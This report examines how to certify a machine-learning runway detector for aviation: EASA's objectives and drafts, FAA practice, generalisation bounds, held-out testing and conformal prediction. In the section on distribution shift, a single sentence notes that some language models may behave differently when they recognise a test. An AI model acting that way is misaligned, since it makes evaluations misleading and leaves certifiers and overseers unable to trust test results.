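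EASA does treat a missing bound as a reason for restriction in *unsupervised learning*. The training data have no labels, so the developer cannot calculate a training error to compare with the true error, and EASA expects LM-04 and LM-14 to be harder to satisfy. Partly for that reason, it limits unsupervised learning for now to assurance level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, and to the corresponding levels for air traffic systems.

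The same reasoning could apply to a large supervised network whose developer has only a useless theoretical bound and a small test set. The labels would make a good bound possible in principle, but the certifier would have no more assurance about that particular network.

### Proposed Issue 03 and the draft rules

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems share the work under human oversight. The runway network would be at Level 1 if it only advised the pilot, and could be at Level 3 if it helped to land an aircraft with nobody on board.

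The draft reportedly splits LM-04 into two objectives, S-LM-06 before testing and SU-LM-14 after it. The split makes sense given the conflict between LM-04 and LM-14, because a test can contradict a prediction made beforehand, and a limit computed afterwards can use all the test data. But unless S-LM-06 also sets a standard for how tight the earlier bound must be, a developer with a large network could again comply by submitting a bound too loose to be useful.

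mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes how it treats more general systems. EASA regards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any task, as outside what anyone can certify at present. Large language models are within the draft's scope, and applicants may use off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation. These models fit badly with a bound computed from training data, because the applicant usually has no access to the data. A test-based bound would still be possible if the applicant could show that none of the test material had been in the training set.

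According to mefby, the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to gather data. This could help the runway developer more than a better theorem would, because the images would come from real approaches.

EASA is developing the binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published its proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the NPA as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it excludes Level 3.

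The NPA also appears to limit how critical the AI's function may be. Where that limit falls matters for the runway network, which could need level A or B. Continuous learning, in which a system keeps changing in service, also appears to remain excluded. EASA had already ruled it out in Issue 02, which requires the applicant to confirm that the system cannot learn online. The exclusion follows from the use of bounds, since a network that kept changing would keep needing new bounds.

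AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aircraft certification. EASA's September list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second.

The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base the rulemaking on Issue 02, so LM-04 and its caveat about loose bounds are still relevant, even though a newer draft is in circulation.

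### The industry standard and the American approach

The industry committee's draft standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, could settle much of what these objectives mean in practice. The committee published a statement of its concerns in 2021 and has been working on the standard since. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop, still gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date.

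The standard will initially focus on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which suits the runway network. It will work alongside DO-178C and the existing standards for aircraft systems and electronic hardware. EASA intends to use it to help complete the means of compliance for its own objectives. If the standard accepts a limit calculated from test data, applicants will have little reason to spend money on theoretical bounds.

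The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal work on the subject in about 2022, later than EASA. It prefers to learn from actual applications, so unlike EASA it first establishes what evidence particular uses need and leaves broader standards for later. An applicant with an unusual design works through the difficulties with the FAA in an *issue paper*, which records a certification question and its resolution for one project. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* continues this approach.

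EASA, by contrast, wrote general objectives first and is now turning them into rules. It has less freedom to wait than the FAA because Article 108 of the AI Act ties European aviation rules to the Act.

In practice, the runway developer can find out earlier with EASA than with the FAA whether it must provide a bound. EASA applicants can read LM-04 years before they apply, but they may find that nobody has a satisfactory theoretical method of meeting it. FAA applicants have no equivalent general objective to plan around. They can propose evidence that suits their system, but they may learn late in the project that the agency wants something else.

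The FAA's approach seems better suited to a theory that is still changing, since an issue paper can use whatever method is credible at the time. EASA's approach makes it easier to treat applicants consistently. A manufacturer that wants approval from both would benefit from collecting a large, independent test set early, because the same data could support a bound for EASA and a performance claim for the FAA.

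## Generalisation bounds computed from training data

A developer without a large independent test set could try to use the million training images as evidence instead, but the formula that EASA quotes guaranteed only that the runway network's error was at most 83%. A simpler bound, based on the number of bits needed to describe the network, shows why such bounds are so large.

### Counting the possible networks

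Suppose that before looking at the training images, the developer fixes a code that gives every network that training might produce its own string of k bits. There are only 2^k such strings, so training can produce at most 2^k different networks. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. Call a network bad if its true error is above ε. A bad network answers a random image correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
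2. It answers n independent images correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. There are at most 2^k bad networks, so the probability that any of them gets a perfect score is at most 2^k · e^(−εn).
4. Set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε.

The result is

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with true error above ε makes at least one error on the training images. In that case, if the trained network made no errors on them, its true error is at most ε.

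The table applies this to the runway example, with n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Length of the description | Guaranteed limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| 140 bits | 0.01%, the required one in 10,000 |
| 100,000 bits | 7% |
| 1,000,000 bits (a million weights at 1 bit each) | 69% |
| 32,000,000 bits (a million weights at 32 bits each) | 2,218% |

To meet the requirement, the developer would have to describe the network in about 140 bits, enough for 17 characters of plain text. A network that takes 100,000 bits to describe would need 693 million labelled images.

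Much of the looseness comes from step 3, which adds up the probabilities as if each bad network did well by chance on different training images. Two networks that differ slightly in one weight will usually do well by chance on the same images, so the sum counts nearly the same event many times.

The developer has to fix the code in advance. Otherwise they could assign the finished network the one-bit string "1" and claim an error below four in a million. It is just as important that the images are independent. If the million images came in bursts of 600 from the same approach, n would be only about 1,700, the number of independent approaches, and the formula could not give a bound below 0.18% however short the description is.

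Only choices made using these images count towards the k bits. A network chosen without them has k = 0, which is why 30,000 error-free held-out images can support the requirement. In a useful intermediate case, the developer trains the network on other images, freezes it, and uses the million images only to set four 32-bit numbers, such as decision thresholds. These numbers take 128 bits, so the limit is just under one in 10,000 if the tuned network makes no errors on the million images.

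*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its bounds concern the choice of a prompt, the text instruction given to a model whose weights are fixed. Even so, there are so many possible prompts that a bound treating them all as equally likely can be vacuous when there is little data.

If the network makes some training errors, a common version of the bound adds a square root to the training error:

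true error ≤ training error + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For 100,000 bits the added term is 19 percentage points, compared with 7 in the error-free version.

### VC dimension and margins

Theorists usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes the number of possible networks infinite. The VC dimension avoids this problem by counting behaviours instead of networks. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a family of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot separate any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is three.

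The lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, give a limit for common networks that grows like the number of layers times the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of weights. For a million weights in 20 layers, this is about 280 million, ignoring constants, compared with a million images. The resulting bound has to hold for every data source and every network in the family, which makes it nearly the best possible in the worst case but useless for most deep networks.

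Margin bounds depend on the network that training produced. The *margin* is the amount by which the network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. A network with wide margins and small weights would give the same answers if its weights changed slightly, so the weights can be specified less precisely.

These bounds need not depend on the number of weights, but they depend on other large quantities. Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe a bound that multiplies together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. If that measure is 2 for each of 20 layers, then with inputs of size 1 and a million images, the complexity is about 4,700. A margin bound then divides the complexity by the margin, which is the difference between the scores for "runway" and "no runway", so that difference would have to be far more than 4,700 for the result to be useful.

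### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise the count of bits. The developer chooses two probability distributions over networks: a *prior* P, which must not depend on the training data, and a *posterior* Q, which may. The bound covers a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for every image. Write R(Q) for its true error and R̂(Q) for its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

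R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. When the training error is zero, a sharper version removes the square root:

R(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

If the prior gives the trained network a probability of 2^−k and the posterior always picks that network, then KL(Q‖P) is k ln 2 and the bound is almost the same as the description-length bound. The extra logarithmic term reduces the runway network's allowance from 140 bits to about 129.

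The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that weights add less to the bound when they are specified less precisely. Suppose the prior adds random noise to the network's starting weights, and the posterior adds the same amount of noise to its trained weights. If each of a million weights has moved by an amount equal to the typical noise, the bound is 50%. The bound would meet the runway requirement only if a typical weight moved by no more than about one seventy-fifth of the noise and the network still answered perfectly with the noise added.

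Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2017 by searching directly for the posterior that minimised the bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), their result covered a randomised three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Useful bounds are still difficult to obtain for larger networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a classical PAC-Bayes bound of 946.8% for a network with 4.2 million weights, trained on 60,000 MNIST images, whose test error was 0.82%. The paper also proposes a bound based on distributions over the data, which gives 8.78% for the same network and hardly changes with network size. The proposal is very new, so a certifier would want independent confirmation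 of the proof. Even if the proof is right, the new bound is looser than the limit of about 1% already supported by 82 errors on 10,000 test images.

A better formula can tighten a bound a little. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compared several formulas on language models that grade other models' output. A generalised form of Catoni's bound was the tightest, and the choice of formula made a measurable difference whichever compression method was used. But no formula will make a bound useful if its KL term is thousands of times too large.

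A more effective approach is to use some of the data to choose the prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) says that such priors produce strong models and tight bounds, although it does not use them itself. It describes the best bounds for neural networks without them as significantly weaker than ordinary estimates from a test set. If the developer trains the whole network on half the images and then makes no further changes to it, the KL term is zero and the other half serves as a test set. Much of the strength of data-dependent priors therefore comes from the principle behind held-out testing.

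The randomised network is also awkward for certification, because it could give two different answers to the same picture. The developer could install a majority vote over the posterior instead. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the possible networks are wrong, so the vote's true error is at most twice R(Q). An accurate vote would require running many networks at once, and an aircraft's computer may not have the capacity for that.

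Some recent methods bound the error of the ordinary network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the network's held-out error and measures of agreement and stability. It also summarises the approach of *Bound to Disagree* (2026), which trains a second, simpler network, bounds that network's error, and measures how often the two networks disagree. The original network can be wrong only where the simpler one is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of the two rates. For the runway network, that sum must stay below one in 10,000, so the simpler network must itself meet the requirement.

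### Why networks that can fit anything are hard to bound

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks can fit training images whose labels are random. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, although the same kind of network trained on the real labels may do very well.

A bound that treats all the networks in a flexible family alike therefore can't be useful. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to label a million images with yes or no, and a family that can fit all of them contains at least that many networks. A code that gives every network the same length needs at least a million bits, which puts the limit on the error rate at 69% or more, worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. A useful bound must give shorter codes to the networks that training finds when the labels make sense.

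Bounds that hold for every network in a family at once rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that the training error is close to the true error for all of them. Such bounds may fail even if the family includes only the networks that training really produces, because they compare each network with every typical training set, including sets it was not trained on. If every typical training set has some network in the family that gets it mostly wrong despite a low true error, the bound has to allow for that mismatch, even though training would never produce the mismatch. Nagarajan and Kolter concluded in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning. Gerchinovitz and colleagues cite this result as a reservation about bounds based on the size of the weights.

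Any bound computed only from the training set and the finished network has another limit, of a kind that Gastpar and colleagues have studied. The runway network might get all million training images right and also be right about every other image. Alternatively, the labels might be coin flips, in which case the network has memorised all million of them and will get half of all new images wrong. The developer could have exactly the same images, labels and network in both cases, so the bound on the error rate must also be the same. It has to be at least 50% to be true in the second case, which makes it extremely loose in the first.

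A bound that holds with 95% confidence may be false for 5% of training sets. The chance that at least one network with a 100,000-bit description matches a million random labels is at most one in 2^900,000. A bound can therefore give low error limits to networks with short descriptions and almost never be false. However, it will be loose for any accurate network that has a long description in the chosen code.

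So no formula of this kind can be tight for every network and every source of data. For a certifier, a bound that is always valid and is small for the product under review would be enough, but the developer has to commit to the code or prior before knowing whether it suits the network.

### Bounds for language models

Much of the recent progress has been on large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Their training sets are enormous, and nobody has to label them because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

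In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one independent example and applied the square-root version of the description-length bound. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 124 million weights, far too many for the number of documents, so they trained a compressed variant from scratch, in which a much shorter list of numbers determines all the weights. Its bound on the next-token error was 96.41%, slightly better than random guessing. The normally trained model predicted text much better, but its bound was vacuous. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

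In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. This raised n to 1.2 trillion for one dataset, so they could compute bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models with no compression beyond *quantisation*, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The bound on next-token error was 47.50% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.26% for the one with 70 billion. At 2 bits per weight, the square-root term adds roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, and this difference outweighs the larger model's better predictions.

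Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the proof is limited to a narrower claim about how well the model would do on the contexts in the data if someone redrew the next token in each. This claim is substantial for language, where many sentences could continue in several ways, but it would be nearly useless for the runway network, because the right answer for a given picture doesn't vary.

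In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) made the main penalty proportional to the number of bits per token rather than to its square root. They bounded the *loss*, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that came next. For a typical model, they estimate a training loss of about 2 nats per token and a penalty of 1.8, which gives a bound of about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. Random guessing would mean choosing among all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary they assume.

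*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best bounds so far for language models trained with the usual balance of size and data. Its method encodes a model as instructions for rebuilding it instead of a list of its weights. A "student" model generates candidate training text, a "teacher" model trained on real data picks which candidates the student learns from, and the code records only the picks. Recording them takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, the penalty was 0.26 nats. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.8 nats above, since a token usually spans several characters.

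The table shows what each bound covers. The 2024 work also included models of antibody sequences, which have a vocabulary of only 29 tokens.

| Work | Quantity bounded | Bound | Random guessing | Model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Next-token error on new documents | 96.41% | 99.99% | GPT-2 variant trained in compressed form |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Next-token error in contexts from the data | 47.50% | 99.99% | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight |
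| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | The same, for antibody sequences | 19.40% | 96.56% | Quantised model with 94 million weights |
| Finzi and colleagues | Next-token loss in contexts from the data | About 3.8 nats | About 11 nats | Typical quantised model with smoothed predictions |
| Qiu and colleagues | Next-character loss in contexts from the data | 1.38 nats | 4.56 nats | Student model with smoothed predictions |

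"Smoothed" means that the model mixes its predictions with a small amount of random guessing, which stops the loss from becoming infinite. None of these bounds covers a full-precision model as its developer trained it. They could still support certification if the manufacturer installed the compressed version, but that version would have to be accurate enough for the job, which the first GPT-2 variant was not.

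The size of the limit is a bigger obstacle. Qiu and colleagues reach about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. If someone adapted their method to image classifiers and matched that rate, a runway network with a million weights would have a limit of 69%, and its description would still be about 7,000 times too long.

### Explaining learning and certifying a product

Many researchers in this field would reply that they never aimed at certification. Finzi and colleagues, for example, set out to explain why larger language models generalise better. A loose bound can help explain generalisation if it rises and falls with the real error for the right reasons.

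There is some good evidence that compression bounds track generalisation. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the words in each training sequence, the bounds worsened, as expected if the models had been using word order. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Their bound was best after about one pass and then worsened while the training loss kept falling, which is consistent with the model starting to memorise its data.

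The explanation is incomplete, though. In the main experiments of Finzi and colleagues, with 4 bits per weight, the largest parts of the penalty did not shrink as the models grew. The improvement came from other terms, including the training loss. The later code from Qiu and colleagues shrinks relative to the number of weights, which makes the account more convincing. But a short description shows only that training found a simple model, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not explain why training finds one. Other bounds are worse explanations, such as the weight-based measures that the MLEAP project found misleading.

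Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. This looseness matters for certification because a certifier has to compare the bound's value with a limit.

The reply seems right about the better compression bounds, which could have a modest use in a safety case. Suppose the developer compresses the runway network to 500,000 bits without causing any training errors. The bound on its error rate is then 35%, 3,500 times what the requirement allows. It would still show, with 95% confidence, that the compressed network has not simply memorised a million labels. A network that had only memorised them would misclassify half of all new images if runways appear in half of them.

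## Guarantees from held-out tests

The 30,000 held-out images give a far tighter upper bound on the runway network's error rate than the million training images do, and the proof uses only elementary probability.

### The binomial bound

Suppose the finished network has a true error of p, and the developer tests it on n independent images. It gets each image right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer looks for the value of p at which an error-free test would have only a 5% chance of happening. Any larger error rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

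p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. An error-free test needs at least 29,956 images to support the requirement, so the developer's 30,000 are enough.

If the network makes k errors, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

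C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images the network gets wrong. The table gives the results for the runway network at 95% confidence.

| Errors in the test | Limit from 30,000 images | Images needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 | about 77,500 |

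The developer has to fix the size of the test in advance. If a team plans to use 30,000 images, sees one error and then extends the test to 47,400, a bad network has two chances to pass, so the confidence level is below 95%.

A network that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If it errs on one image in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting all 30,000 right. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs an error rate of about one in 585,000. A developer with a small test set therefore needs a network far more accurate than required.

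The proof of the binomial bound doesn't depend on weights, layers or training, so the bound would hold equally well for a lookup table or a human inspector, as long as the developer fixed the object under test before seeing the test images. Training-data bounds are so loose because they must allow for other possible networks. The binomial bound needs no such allowance because training never used the test images. A certifier can therefore rely on it without a theory of deep learning, and new discoveries about deep learning can't invalidate it.

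The bound covers only the kind of error that the test counted. The runway requirement counts missed runways and false reports together, but a safety assessment might need a separate limit on missed runways. If half the test images show a runway, only 15,000 of them can reveal a miss, and the bound rises to one miss per 5,000 runway images. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures but not their kind. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

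### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion independent tests without an error. For a failure rate per flight hour, that means about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

Two papers from 1993 made this into a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000. A single failure would still be too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

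They also rejected the shortcut of repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the extrapolation implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The shortcut looks even worse for a neural network, because retraining to correct one error can change the network's output for any other image.

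Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. A system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. A runway network that made one decision per landing might qualify. At that speed, a thousand computers could run three billion simulated landings in three and a half days, but somebody would have to supply three billion independent, realistic landings with the right answer for each.

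Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that an observer with no prior belief about a system, who has watched it run for t hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. To give it an even chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one.

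They then examined other evidence that might fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, there is still about a one in twelve chance that the next project falls short. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining the evidence helps, but not enough in their judgment. They did not think the target was unreasonable, since even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

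The arithmetic still holds, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests, so the doubt is now whether the simulation and its source of correct answers are trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others had often credited them with figures such as one in 10,000. They objected to people citing their work to defend certifying software without any numerical argument.

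Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests of autonomous vehicles with evidence from their design and verification, using Bayesian methods intended to avoid overconfidence.

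Salako and Muhammad describe two further approaches. In staged deployment, a manufacturer starts with limited use and claims only that the system will be safe for the near future, then extends the claim as safe operation accumulates. The early users carry part of the risk. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then gives those results less weight. If dangerous conditions arise in one landing in 1,000, three million error-free tests in those conditions would bound their contribution to the failure rate at one in a billion. The developer would still need either billions of tests for ordinary landings or some other reason to believe the network never fails in them.

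### Conformal prediction

The binomial bound says how often the network is wrong, but gives no hint about which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction does give a hint, because its sets of possible answers depend on the network's own confidence scores. For most classifiers, these are shares that add up to 1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, which has four steps:

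1. Freeze the network and set aside n labelled images that it has never seen, called the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration image a score of 1 minus the confidence that the network placed in the right answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Choose the permitted miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For each new image, output every answer whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

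The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the images carries no information. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest m positions is m/(n + 1), and step 3 sets m so that this is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate network, though its sets will be too large to be useful.

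To guarantee a miss rate of one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration images. With 9,998, step 3 would require the 9,999th score in a list of only 9,998. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles this case by adding an infinite score to the end of the list. An infinite cutoff admits every answer, so the output for every image would be "runway or no runway", which is always correct but doesn't show whether a runway is present.

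With all 30,000 held-out images, the cutoff is the third-highest score. Suppose this is 0.2, so an answer needs at least 80% confidence to enter the set. If the network gives "runway" 97%, the set contains only "runway". If it gives "runway" 70% and "no runway" 30%, the set is empty, and the system could leave the decision to the pilot. Empty sets count as misses, so the method guarantees that wrong answers and empty sets together make up about one image in 10,000. For a yes/no question and a very accurate network, the method amounts to using the held-out images to choose a confidence threshold.

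Conformal prediction is more useful when the network also has to locate the runway. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to detectors that draw a box around the runway. The next stage of the landing system needs the whole runway inside the box, so the method measures how far each side of the predicted box falls short on the calibration images and enlarges later boxes accordingly. Each side has its own cutoff and a quarter of the permitted miss rate. For a total miss rate of one in 10,000, each side may miss only one in 40,000, which requires at least 39,999 calibration images, more than the runway developer has. Using the largest of the four shortfalls as a single score would bring the minimum back to 9,999. In either case, the guarantee covers only runways that the detector found, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

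The promised rate is an average in two respects. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) explains that it averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Some sets give a cutoff that is too low. With 9,999 images and the highest score as the cutoff, the chance that the real miss rate exceeds one in 10,000 is 0.9999^9,999, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, and so give a certifier 95% confidence in the system under review, the developer needs 29,956 images, the same number as for the binomial bound.

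The rate is also an average over new images. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is in fog, and the set leaves out the right answer in 5% of foggy images but almost never otherwise. The overall miss rate is about one in 20,000, well within the guarantee, but in fog it is one in 20. No method can fix this completely. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible with a finite sample and no assumptions about the data. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only way to meet such a guarantee is to output every possible answer every time.

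A developer can instead give guarantees for groups. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides them for a chosen class of groups or changes in the data. The simplest version calibrates each group separately, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in 10,000 at each of 20 airports would take about 200,000 images. A condition that the developer did not list has no separate guarantee.

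### What breaks these guarantees

**Correlated images.** Errors can cluster because a system's inputs may drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while (Salako and Zhao, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). If the 30,000 test images were 30 pictures each of 1,000 runways, and the network always got either all or none of a runway's pictures right, the developer would have only 1,000 independent tests. The limit would then be 0.3%, thirty times too high.

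An error-free test does not reveal this, because strongly dependent tests also produce long runs without errors. Salako and Zhao found situations in which an assessor should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with some failures. The safest fix is to use one image per runway, or to count each runway as one test. The developer would then need about 30,000 runways to support the original requirement.

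**Reuse of the test set.** Suppose a team tests up to 20 networks on the same images and submits the first one that makes no errors. Each bad network has a chance of passing by luck, so the team has to divide the 5% among the 20 attempts. The limit becomes ln(20/0.05)/30,000, or about one in 5,000, and meeting the requirement would take about 60,000 images. This calculation holds even if the team designs each network after hearing that the last one failed, provided the team learns nothing else from the test. If an independent laboratory kept the images and reported only "pass" or "fail", one test set could be used for many more attempts.

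**Distribution shift.** The guarantees apply to images from the same source as the test images, but the aircraft may meet a different mixture in service. If no kind of image is more than w times as common in service as in the test, the error rate in service is at most w times the rate in the test. At the windy airport in the earlier example, images from the outer tenth of the approach cone were five times as common as in the test, so w was 5. To allow for such airports, the developer would need to show an error rate of one in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 test images without an error.

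If the developer knows how the mixture has changed, weighting can be more efficient. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) uses the weights that survey statisticians apply when a sample contains too many people of one kind and too few of another. Estimating the weights from the data weakens the guarantee. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* explains that the simple ranking proof then fails, and its theorem needs extra error terms.

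Weighting the test images cannot account for conditions that the test never included. If 1% of images in service come from such conditions, the network could get all of them wrong, and the error rate could be 100 times the limit. The developer has to collect new images or stop the system from relying on the network in those conditions. Dario and colleagues give example operating ranges for a landing system, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees. A monitor can check limits like these, but an unfamiliar kind of haze is much harder to detect. Some language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would be another difference between test and service conditions.

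**Rare conditions.** A condition that affects one image in 100,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a test set of 30,000. The network could fail every time the condition occurs and still have a true error well below one in 10,000. The bound would be correct, but the runway detector would fail for any aircraft that met the condition on its final approach.

The developer can test each known rare condition separately, but this takes many images. Suppose the certifier wants an error rate of at most one in 10,000 in each of 50 conditions, with 95% confidence that all 50 limits hold. Each condition then needs about 69,000 error-free images, or 3.5 million in total. Simulators could produce that many, but the developer would have to show, for example, that simulated fog causes errors in the same way as real fog.

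### Certifying that a network is exactly right

Some requirements allow no errors, so testing would have to prove the network exactly right. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that this can take an exponential number of examples, however well the examples are chosen, if the network is even slightly larger than its task requires.

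They define a certificate as a set of inputs with correct answers that only the right function can match, out of all the functions a given family of networks can compute. Their clearest result concerns threshold circuits, whose gates switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. If a circuit with at least two layers computes the right function, then in the family of all circuits with one more gate, the extra gate can recognise one particular pattern of input bits and force a wrong answer for it, leaving every other answer unchanged.

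There is one such faulty circuit for each pattern, and each example can expose only the circuit that fails on that example's pattern. If the pattern has t bits, a certificate therefore needs at least 2^t examples. The pattern can include every input bit, so certifying a circuit with 100 input bits would mean checking all 2^100 possible inputs. Some of the same functions need only a manageable number of examples when the extra gate is unavailable. A similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. There, it is enough to add one attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the input, and six more numbers to the model's internal representation of each position.

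This is consistent with the binomial bound, which allows a fixed share of errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis confirm that a manageable number of examples is enough for the weaker goal of keeping errors within that share. But with 2^100 possible inputs, an error rate of one in 10,000 still means more than 10^26 mistakes.

The faulty circuits in the proof are artificial, and ordinary training might never produce anything like them. To check, the researchers trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit numbers. Ten of the models passed extensive checks but then made errors on a larger test set, typically about five each. No two of the ten failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would have caught all ten models, but a tester choosing at random would have needed 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching them all.

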